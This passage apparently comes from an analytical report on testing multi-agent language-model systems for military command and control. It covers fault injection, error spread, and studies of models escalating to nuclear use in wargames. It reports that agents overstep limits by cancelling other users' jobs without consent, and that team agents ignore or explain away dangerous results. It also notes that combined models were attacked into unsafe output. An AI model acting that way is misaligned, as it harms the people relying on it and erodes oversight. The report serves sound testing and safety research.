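| Faults corrected within two minutes | 62 | 20 |

The earlier fault has higher amplification because more components come after it, but the later one reaches the approver twice as often. Identification receives the track's detection history and can detect that the history contradicts the claim, while the planner receives only the text from ranking. A tester who compared only amplification would put the extra check in the wrong place.

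Time to detection is misleading if the tester leaves out the runs in which nobody noticed the fault. The later fault might have a median detection time of only 12 seconds in the 35 runs where someone noticed it before the deadline, which would make it look easier to catch than the earlier fault.

The tester also needs to know whether a component that corrects errors introduces others. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) defines a *repair* as a step that turns a wrong answer into a right one and a *harm* as the reverse. The *origin* of a failure is the earliest step whose mistake survives into the final answer. Harms can outnumber repairs even when the harm rate is much lower than the repair rate, because most messages are correct to begin with. If 10 messages in 1,000 are wrong, a checker that repairs half of them and harms 1% of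 the rest removes five errors and adds about ten.

These definitions require a known right answer. The simulation's ground truth provides one for tracks, but several response plans may be acceptable. Testers often ask another language model to judge such cases. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, reports that failed runs often finish without any obvious error signal, and that AI judges given the same outputs can disagree about why a run failed. Fault injection can help here too, since the tester can check whether a judge finds the inserted fault. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), developers have used inserted faults to train a model that traces failures to their source.

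### Choosing the faults

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, provide the most widely used list of ways teams of language-model agents fail. They derived 14 failure modes from a close reading of 150 logs. Their expert annotators agreed well on how to apply the list (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The full collection has 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks for building agent teams, and a language model labelled most of these logs.

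Richard and colleagues suggest injecting at least one fault for each of the 14 modes. The right-hand column below applies this to the air-warning network.

| Category and share of failures | Failure mode | A fault to insert |
|---|---|---|
| System design, 44.2% | Disobeys the task | The planner proposes a response that its instructions rule out |
| | Disobeys its role | The summary adds a recommendation of its own |
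| | Repeats a step | Ranking sends the same radar request ten times |
| | Loses earlier conversation | The planner loses a withdrawal it has already received |
| | Doesn't know when to stop | The planner keeps revising an option after its approval |
| Misalignment between agents, 32.3% | Restarts the conversation | The planner discards its current options and begins again |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | The planner guesses which track "the northern aircraft" means |
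| | Drifts from the task | The summary describes the weather and omits a track |
| | Withholds information | Identification sends a label without its confidence |
| | Ignores another agent | Ranking disregards a withdrawal |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | The planner reasons against interception, then proposes it |
| Checking, 23.5% | Stops too early | The planner sends a half-finished option |
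| | Checks little or nothing | The summary doesn't check that a track still exists |
| | Checks wrongly | The summary confirms a track that fusion has withdrawn |

The list is useful as a checklist of failures to look for in a command network, but its percentages are a poor guide to failures there because they come from older models doing tasks such as programming and mathematics. For instance, withholding information accounts for under 1% of the failures, but in the air-warning network a missing confidence value could lead to a confident recommendation based on a doubtful track.

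A tester who covered all 14 modes would also miss some faults, because the list describes only mistakes by agents. It omits a jammed link that delays a withdrawal. It also omits the earlier case in which the planner relies on the steerable radar while the ranking component moves it elsewhere, since neither component has made a mistake.

Later studies suggest that faults in checking deserve more attention than their 23.5% share implies. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to agents conducting investigations and found that incorrect checking was the failure mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case, similar to the air-warning chain, in which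 later steps committed to a confident probability without ever checking whether the evidence from earlier steps had any substance.

Some failures begin only when agents see each other's work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions between agents on medicine, finance, coding and other subjects. Failures to correct errors and to reach sound joint decisions were a bigger problem than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many problems appeared after agents first read each other's answers. Sometimes a minority of agents had the right answer and the group suppressed it. This could happen in a headquarters where planning agents debate options. It is less relevant to the air-warning network, whose components mostly pass messages in one direction, though the shared log lets one component influence another's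 later work.

### Topology

Richard and colleagues claim that the spread of an error depends more on the network's topology than on the error itself. If this is true, comparing a few topologies is a better use of a tester's time than trying hundreds of different faults. The studies they cite support only part of this claim.

Xie and colleagues planted a single false statement and recorded the share of agents that adopted it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent did. They also compared four topologies, and the error didn't fade in any of them. By the end, the statement had reached all the agents in a star, where everything passes through a hub, and 98% in a mesh, where agents talk to each other directly, though it spread more slowly in the mesh. It reached 92% in a layered network and 82% in a layered network with sideways links.

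These agents repeatedly reused each other's text, which makes a false statement more likely to persist. In the air-warning network, only the planner, the summary and their shared log work this way, so the percentages do not indicate how fusion or identification would behave. The remedy tested by Xie and colleagues may transfer better. They added software that records which earlier message each claim came from and intervenes when a doubtful claim spreads. In at least 89% of runs, it prevented the error from taking hold by the end.

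Barrak's study used only one topology, a chain of three language models that plan, execute and criticise, so it can't show that topology matters more than the error, although Richard and colleagues also cite it for that claim. It does show how much the last model in a chain can affect the score. On 127 programming questions, simple chains ending in Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99%, whichever models came before it. Chains ending in GPT-4o scored 72% to 73%, even when Gemini had done the planning and execution. GPT-4o scored 69% on its own, so as a critic it must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. The pattern was much weaker on the other two sets of questions.

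When Barrak introduced a structured handover, with validated output in a consistent format, a chain of only Claude models improved from 61% to 98% on the programming questions. No chain gained more than four percentage points on logic questions. The questions were multiple-choice, so part of the large gain on programming may come from fixing answers that the simple chain had garbled, rather than from better reasoning. The result is a good reason to test whether the commander's summary in a command network introduces errors as well as receiving them. It gives little idea of how much a structured format would improve a free-text plan.

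The largest comparison of topologies is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with the same computing budget for single agents and teams. The team designs included independent agents whose outputs a program simply joined, agents that debated each other, and a centralised team in which an orchestrator checked the others' work. Kim and colleagues reported error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating agents and 4.4 for the centralised team.

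The figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the logs. The first figure can't mean that the team failed 17 times as often as one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit for a team that fails whenever at least one member's error survives. Such a team of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as a single agent with the same error rate, and the teams behind these figures had at most four agents.

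The effect on task failures was much smaller. On average, a single agent failed 53% of tasks, independent agents 63% and the centralised team 54%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other aspects of coordination, their amplification measure was no longer a statistically significant predictor of performance. Multiplying a component's error rate by 17.2 or 4.4 would therefore not give a reliable estimate of a command network's error rate.

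The type of task made more difference. Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents could study separate sources at the same time. Every team design did 39% to 70% worse than single agents on a planning task in the game *Minecraft*, because each step depended on the one before. Combining intelligence reports looks more like the financial task, while scheduling an air defence in which each sortie limits the next looks more like the planning task. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to test these functions separately.

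Kim and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with Xie and colleagues' on the value of a hub. Kim and colleagues found that the centralised team contained errors best, while Xie and colleagues found that the star spread them fastest. This is probably because Kim and colleagues' orchestrator checked its agents' work, whereas a hub that accepts a false statement passes it to everyone. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites an experiment with deliberately faulty agents in which hierarchical oversight worked better than open discussion, and other research that supported moderately sparse links. In a command network with headquarters at its centre, headquarters may therefore be the most informative place to insert a fault.

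### Agents that leave safety to each other

An error can also spread because every agent treats it as somebody else's responsibility. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt provided early evidence that combining safe models can produce an unsafe system. Two language models that each complied with fewer than 3% of attacks when targeted alone produced unsafe outputs 43% of the time when combined. Richard and colleagues point out that this was an adversary combining models, not an orchestrated command system. The models are also old by now, so the result supports testing the whole network but is weak evidence of the risk in a current one.

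More recent experiments have examined teams with no adversary. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. Each had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

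Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and 12 to 17 points for the others. A tester therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability, or from how a team using the same model behaves on another task.

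Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they noticed fewer dangerous results. When they noticed one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the difference shrank to four points after the analysis accounted for testing, noticing and attempting repairs. These behaviours statistically explain 84% of the gap. On the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

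The 84% figure may be too high, because the language model that labelled these behaviours knew how each run had turned out. The model had to support each label with a quotation, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The tests of remedies are better evidence of the cause, since the researchers themselves changed who was responsible.

Having agents review each other's work didn't consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped two models on the sepsis task but not consistently elsewhere. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this role with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The specification alone made decisions somewhat more cautious but didn't make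 agents more likely to test the system.

The air-warning network divides responsibility similarly. Each component has a narrow job, and none checks that the aircraft on the commander's screen exist. The finding suggests giving this task to a specific component or officer rather than relying on reviews at every handover. However, a component with authority to overrule the others could remove a real aircraft, so the analyst would have to add it to the control structure and repeat the hazard analysis. The size of the gap in a command network is unknown, because the experiments used only Claude models and, on these two tasks, the agents were writing software rather than responding to a developing situation.

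### Agents that serve different users

Srinivasan's agents shared a goal, but in a joint or coalition headquarters each service or nation may have its own agent, and these agents may compete for the same tanker aircraft or radar. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied civilian versions of this problem in *Worse Together*, comparing one agent that served all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Their 77 scenarios involved shared computing budgets, a fully booked clinic, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes. They usually ran each scenario 20 times with each arrangement.

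The single agent produced better group outcomes than the teams in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. These teams achieved 7% when they could not communicate. When team size increased from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol.

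GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a test that measured only the group's total result would reward it. In a military network, one service's agent might improve the overall score by cancelling another service's reconnaissance request without the authority to do so.

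More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents also shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams booked 81% of urgent patients successfully without direct messages and 70% with them. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, some agent eventually held all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases the team missed, so lack of information wasn't the main problem for this model. Telling agents not to put off urgent patients, along with giving them rules about acting on information and completing bookings, raised success from about 70% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent. In the computing-budget scenarios, adding a team leader helped at every team size.

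These results are relevant to command networks in which agents compete for resources, but using a single agent may not be possible there because it would need to see everyone's requests, which secrecy rules between allies may forbid. The remedies also differed between settings, so an instruction that fixed the problem in the clinic should be tested before a headquarters uses it. The air-warning network has one approver and one chain, so it would face the problem only if a neighbouring sector's agent could also direct its steerable radar.

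### Components that share a model

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid and colleagues (2025) list monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same model share failures, among the main ways a group of agents can fail. Richard and colleagues cite Bommasani and colleagues (2022), who found that shared underlying models make supposedly independent decisions more alike in vision and language tasks. They recommend that armed forces buy from more than one supplier.

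Average results can hide dependence between agents. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes 24 groups of nine agents that had to split between two options, A and B. Total demand for A was almost the same whether the agents in a group shared one random number (160 of 216 requests) or each received its own (158 of 216). But separate numbers changed the mix of choices within groups, which allowed nine groups to complete every job. The setting is artificial, and the agents differed in their inputs, not their models. The result still suggests that testers should record which components fail together as well as how often each one fails.

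The case for using a different supplier is strongest where one component checks another. Suppose the planner and the summary each make a serious error in 1% of runs. If the network relies on the summary to catch the planner's errors, a bad plan gets through only when both go wrong, which happens in one run in 10,000 if their errors are independent and one in 100 if they always coincide. But if each does a separate job and the result is sound only when both are right, independent errors are slightly worse, affecting about 2% of runs compared with 1% if the errors coincide. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* notes that agents working on different subtasks provide no redundancy.

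The main argument against diverse suppliers is that a second model may be worse. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. The centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained two points, mostly because of their stronger member. In Barrak's study, however, a chain of three different models with structured handovers came within 1.5 points of three copies of the best model on every set of questions. Both studies measured average accuracy. Neither tested whether diverse suppliers make simultaneous failures less likely, which is the reason for using them.

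Models from different suppliers may also share weaknesses. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, incorrect checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones for all three models tested, each from a different developer. However, *MAESTRO* found distinct patterns of failure in different models, and Paliskara and colleagues' Claude and GPT agents behaved very differently towards those they worked with. Buying models from two companies therefore makes some difference, but it does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

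A tester can measure the benefit of adding a second model by giving both models the same cases. If each model misses 20 of 1,000 hostile tracks and their errors are independent, the expected number of tracks missed by both is 0.4. If both miss eight of the same tracks, the second model catches only 60% of what the first one misses. The cases should include attempts at deception, and the result applies only to that pair of models.

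## Deciding whether a simulation can be believed

In the invented fault-injection results, a false claim inserted before identification reached the screens in 44 of 100 runs. An officer who relies on that figure assumes that the simulated network behaves like the real one. Validation tests this assumption for a stated purpose, because a simulation accurate enough to compare two wirings may be too crude to estimate a violation rate.

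### Validation step by step

The analyst first writes down the question the simulation has to answer and how large an error would matter. For the air-warning network, the question might be how often a withdrawn track stays on a screen for more than 60 seconds under moderate jamming, and the answer might need to be right to within a factor of two. The analyst can then decide which parts of the simulation can be crude. This one has to model the delay on every link carefully, but it can be crude about the fighters' fuel consumption, which hardly affects the answer. If headquarters later uses the same simulation to decide how many fighters to keep on alert, fuel consumption will matter and the analyst must validate the simulation again.

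Next, the analyst chooses real data for comparison, preferably before seeing the simulation's results, to avoid the temptation to pick data that fit them. Suitable data might include radar recordings from the coast, delays measured on the headquarters' own equipment, and logs from a live exercise. The analyst should withhold some of the data from the builder. If the builder adjusts the clutter model until it reproduces January's false tracks, this shows only that the model can fit January's data, so the test should use data from February.

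The analyst then tests the parts, comparing the radar model with the recordings, the link model with the measured delays, and each surrogate with the component it replaces. The whole simulation is tested next, because accurate parts can still form an inaccurate simulation if the builder has connected them wrongly. Suppose the simulation predicts that 95% of withdrawals reach the screens within 48 seconds. In an exercise with 40 withdrawals, about two should take longer, but nine do. If the simulation were right, nine or more late withdrawals would occur in about one exercise in 8,000, so the analyst should look for a delay that the simulation leaves out.

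A simulation's overall results can also match reality because errors in its components cancel out. If the simulated radar creates half as many false tracks as the real one, and the simulated planner mishandles withdrawals twice as often as the real one, the violation rate will look right until someone replaces the planner.

Some inputs will remain guesses, and the analyst varies these to see how much the result depends on them. Suppose a withdrawal normally takes 30 seconds to reach the screens, and a jammer blocks a link in bursts of random length. A withdrawal that meets a burst will miss the 60-second limit if the burst has more than 30 seconds left. If burst lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of *m* seconds, the probability of missing the limit is e^(−30/*m*). This is 0.25% when *m* is 5 and 5% when *m* is 10, so doubling the average burst makes late withdrawals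 20 times as common. If nobody knows which average is right, the analyst has to report a range, and running the simulation more times will not narrow it.

A second team can also build its own simulation from the same description of the network, without seeing the first team's code. Where the two simulations disagree, the teams can find assumptions they did not know they had made. Dekker's two models, for example, disagreed about which of two networks would align faster. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have copied the same mistake from the description or used the same language model to play the enemy.

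Finally, the analyst records where the simulation may not be used. For the air-warning network, the record might exclude watches with more than 60 tracks, jamming bursts longer than any in the test data, and any version of the language model other than the one tested.

### Prediction and possibility

The comparisons above are necessary if the simulation is to predict how often something will happen, but showing that it could happen requires much less evidence. Suppose that in one simulated run, the message withdrawing a track arrives before the message creating it, and the false track remains. Engineers can send the same two messages to the real software in the same order. If the track remains there too, the fault is real, even if the simulation modelled the weather crudely.

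A simulation used to search for possible failures can't provide reassurance, because it may leave out whatever would cause a fault. Its failure counts also mean little, because they depend partly on the conditions the analyst chose. If an analyst looking for trouble puts heavy jamming in half the runs, a failure in 40 runs out of 100 partly reflects that choice. Shanahan's verdict that no simulation captures the whole nuclear command enterprise is therefore a stronger objection to using simulations to predict the enterprise's behaviour than to using them to search for possible failures.

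### Substitutes for data from real crises

The hardest step in checking a simulation of two opposing networks is finding real data. The 2026 campaign against Iran shows AI speeding up one side's targeting, but it provides little evidence of how two AI-equipped forces would react to each other. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that the US Air Force plans to use AI to explore options for both sides in its wargames. At the event Losey covered, a retired general noted that China had not recently fought a major regional war for the US to observe. The official in charge of the Air Force's studies said that even for its own side, the fog of war was "not something we really know how to incorporate".

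Simulations of nuclear crises are also hard to check against the historical record. Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that this record covers about 80 years and contains no nuclear use in a crisis between great powers, which might reflect a strong taboo or good luck. If there had been 20 serious crises, each with a 5% chance of nuclear use, there would still be a 36% chance that all 20 would end without it. The record is therefore consistent both with a simulation that predicts nuclear use in one crisis in 20 and with one that predicts it never happens.

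Exercises can fill part of the gap. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same briefings and options that graduate students had received in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so a random choice would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. A simulation that used these models in place of the students would predict some of their first choices correctly and then do little better than chance.

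Students are also a doubtful substitute for commanders. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead used players with at least ten years' experience in national security to study crises between nuclear powers that have AI. Another approach is to ask experts to judge the simulated opponent. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame designed partly to test whether experts would find an AI adversary's behaviour realistic. Experts can catch nonsense, but they may also reject an unfamiliar move that a real opponent would make.

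Historical battles can help validate the physical parts of a simulation. Moffat and Witty drew on a statistical analysis of past infantry battles, in which attackers' casualties per defending weapon were proportional to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power of 0.685 in open country and about 0.5 in towns. Doubling the ratio raised casualties per defending weapon by about 60% in the open and 40% in towns. The relationship broke down once the attackers came within about 30 metres, when they began to overrun the defenders. A modeller could use this relationship and its limit to check simulated infantry combat, but not to check how a planning agent would behave.

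Past false alarms are more useful for testing a warning network. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a reported US missile attack to be a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would have been much larger. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion. Testers could run a similar case through a network to find out, but its language model was probably trained on accounts of Petrov, so they would need to disguise the case. They would also need to include versions in which the small attack is real, so that a network can't pass by dismissing every report of a small attack.

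Partial tests can also show which of a simulation's results shouldn't be treated as predictions. In the air-warning network, a crisis might start when a false track leads the approver to launch fighters and the launch alarms a neighbouring state. Testers can measure how often false tracks reach the screen and observe how real officers respond, but they can't measure how the neighbour would react. The simulation can therefore support an estimate of how often fighters would take off by mistake, while anything it shows after take-off is only a possibility.

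### Wargames between AI players

Wargames in which language models play opposing states deal almost entirely with events nobody can observe, and people have often read their results as predictions.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight "nation agents" over 14 simulated days. The same language model played all eight nations in a run, and the study compared five models, which newer ones have since replaced. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another language model described the consequences. Each run began in a neutral situation, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and there were ten runs for each combination of model and starting condition.

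Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days. Average escalation scores were always higher at the end than at the beginning, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. Nuclear strikes were rare for most models. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5 ordered an average of 1.2 per run, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 ordered none. GPT-4-Base, which had not been through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, ordered about 20.

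Two years later, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 two-player games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each had a value between −95 and 1,000, which the players couldn't see.

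In 95% of the games (20 of 21), at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but the figure is a share of games rather than decisions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulation's accident rule turned a lesser nuclear step by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack.

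No player chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, and its median highest step was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. Under a deadline, it won 75% of its games, and its median highest step was 900.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences to the text. They gave each model every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose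 a nuclear option ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced a crisis to a choice between attacking and doing nothing, with any attack ending the game. The best outcome for a player was to attack while the other held back, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and finally being attacked while holding back. Four models played 80 games of each version:

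| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how many rounds there will be | 65% |
| The same, with a third player | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who don't know the length but can exchange public messages | 42.5% |

The most direct challenge to the usual reading came in September, in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute, and could propose any move. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear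 use followed. They ran each version only a few times, and say they can't tell whether the models, the goals or the format caused the escalation.

### Why the models escalated

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training data, which they think contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. If they are right, the models are disposed to escalate and would tend to do so in other settings too.

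The models behave differently under identical conditions, which the rules alone can't explain. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, the mix of answers differed significantly between the two models in 27 of the 28 pairs. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold only 17% of the time, while Claude won all its games against other models by escalating.

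However, these dispositions are not very stable. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. A model's behaviour on one subject also did not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time.

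#### Wording

Payne's prompts sometimes encourage nuclear use. In one scenario, success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another, "all options must be considered" when the regime's survival is at stake. Both scenarios also have deadlines, so the wording may explain part of the apparent effect of deadlines, though probably not all of it. A scenario about mineral deposits had a deadline but no such encouragement, and GPT-5.2 still reached levels between 450 and 725 and won both its games.

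Jensen and colleagues tested encouragement directly by adding sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, but only by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues also report in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The rules of the game can't explain this difference, because they are the same in each language.

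In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested simple ways to reduce escalation. They partly repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. This added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking its opponents cut the score by 28%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, cut the score by 48%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation had little effect.

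Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result does show that users can easily change how much the models escalate. But if 50 words can halve the escalation score, a different 50 might double it, and the people who write prompts for a command network may not know which words matter. The nations also still escalated over the 14 days, though less than before. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their experiment didn't measure whether nations achieved their other objectives, so it can't show whether a nation was sensibly restrained or failed to defend itself.

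#### The menu of actions

Payne's players ignored the eight concessions available to them, so a menu of mostly aggressive actions doesn't explain their aggressive play. Jensen and colleagues checked their own menu by repeating a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All of those 14 arms-control answers proposed conditional cooperation, which the original menu had not allowed. The original menu therefore seems to have distorted the arms-control answers more than the escalation answers.

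#### Scoring

The rules of a game can make escalation the sensible choice. In Payne's game, the side that takes the higher step on the escalation ladder gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' steps, and a large enough lead in territory wins. A concession widens the gap and loses territory, so a player trying to win has little reason to make one. The players did not see the steps' numerical values, but they saw the results of earlier turns.

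Another rule rewards nuclear use more directly. A threat against enemy cities has a value of 850, but it counts as only 350 until either side has used a nuclear weapon. Against an opponent at 100, the gap is 250 before the first nuclear strike and 750 afterwards. Payne included the rule to distinguish threatening nuclear war from starting one, but it also gives a player who wants to make an effective threat a reason to use a small nuclear weapon before making it.

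The prompt in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* tells the model that its leaders expect it to win, and that a nuclear launch eliminates the other side and wins immediately. The opponent has no nuclear weapons, and the prompt lists no downside to launching. A model may therefore recommend a launch simply because these rules favour it.

Rules also affect how games end. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which decisive victories were rare and stalemates common. All of Payne's games had a winner, because under his rules the side that is ahead when time runs out wins. Someone who read only one of these studies could form a strong and possibly mistaken view of how nuclear crises end.

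The way an analyst scores actions can also distort results. Rivera and colleagues gave each action a weight, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and added up the weights. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 scored 9.78 without taking any violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat scored 4.44 despite ordering about six violent actions per run and occasional nuclear strikes. A commander worried about war would consider Llama-2-Chat more dangerous, but GPT-4 scored higher, partly because it took roughly three times as many actions.

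Payne's 95% figure has a similar weakness. It counts any step at or above 450, including the threats at 850 and 950, which don't involve firing anything. Such threats came before any nuclear use only three times, so at least 17 of the 21 games would still count if these threats were excluded, apart from any that reached 450 only because of an accident.

#### The interaction itself

Chupilkin's results depend heavily on the structure of the game. The same four models went to war in between 42.5% and 100% of games, depending on what they knew and whether they could communicate. The result for games with a known end follows a familiar argument. In the final round, a player has nothing to gain from keeping the peace, so both expect an attack. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the start. The models' private reasoning often followed this argument explicitly.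 GPT-5.2's behaviour under Payne's deadlines is consistent with this result, and the agreement between two separately built games makes the finding more credible.

Unlike most real crises, wargames often have a final turn that everyone knows about in advance. Rivera and colleagues told their nation agents how long the simulation would last, so some of the escalation may be an artefact of that knowledge.

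Most of the increase in wars with a third player could come simply from having one more player who might attack. If two players attack independently and war occurs in 65% of their games, each attacks about 41% of the time. Adding a third player with the same tendency would raise the share of games that end in war to 79%, close to the 81.3% that Chupilkin found. This calculation is rough because it treats four quite different models as one. The models' reasoning also shifted towards striking first when there were three players.

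The number of decisions matters for the same reason. Suppose every decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the upper limit in Jensen and colleagues' results. A game with two players and 16 turns, about the average length in Payne's study, would then have a 48% chance of at least one nuclear strike. The gap between "under 2%" and "95%" is therefore partly due to the first figure counting answers and the second counting games.

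The evidence suggests that a game's goals and rules largely determine whether models have a reason to escalate, while differences between models affect how readily they do so. League and Dawson's results fit this view, but a few runs can't establish it. A better test would take one game and vary whether a player has orders to win, whether escalation gains territory, whether players choose from a menu, and whether they know when the game will end. Playing each of the 16 resulting versions 30 times with each of three models would take 1,440 games, compared with Payne's 21. League and Dawson call for a similar research programme, with controlled variables and enough runs for statistical tests.

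### From a wargame to a fielded network

None of these five studies gives a validated prediction of what a command network would do. None could compare its results with a real crisis between AI-equipped forces, and Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to the same questions for comparison. Most of the studies state their limits clearly, and Jensen and colleagues vary their inputs with unusual care.

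The studies also leave out most of the network. In the games, one language model plays an entire government or its leader, and its choice takes effect at once. The games have no equivalent of the air-warning network's approver, so they can't show how often a bad proposal would become an order. They also lack the network's other components, so we can't learn from them whether a false track would prompt such a proposal.

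*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) comes closer to command and control by studying which targets models choose. In 90 simulated crises, LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall says the study doesn't predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, but a nearly fourfold difference under the same conditions is a good reason to repeat targeting tests whenever someone replaces the model.

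The games are most useful for suggesting what to test. GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline, so a tester who never mentions one could miss the behaviour that matters most. For the air-warning network, the tester could give the real response planner the same tracks several times under each of several conditions. The tester might tell the planner to "protect the coast" in one condition and to "let no aircraft cross the coast" in another. In others, the tester might mention that the watch ends in ten minutes, change the nationality of the neighbouring state, or add the option of waiting for another radar sweep. The tester would then count how often the planner recommends interception in each condition.

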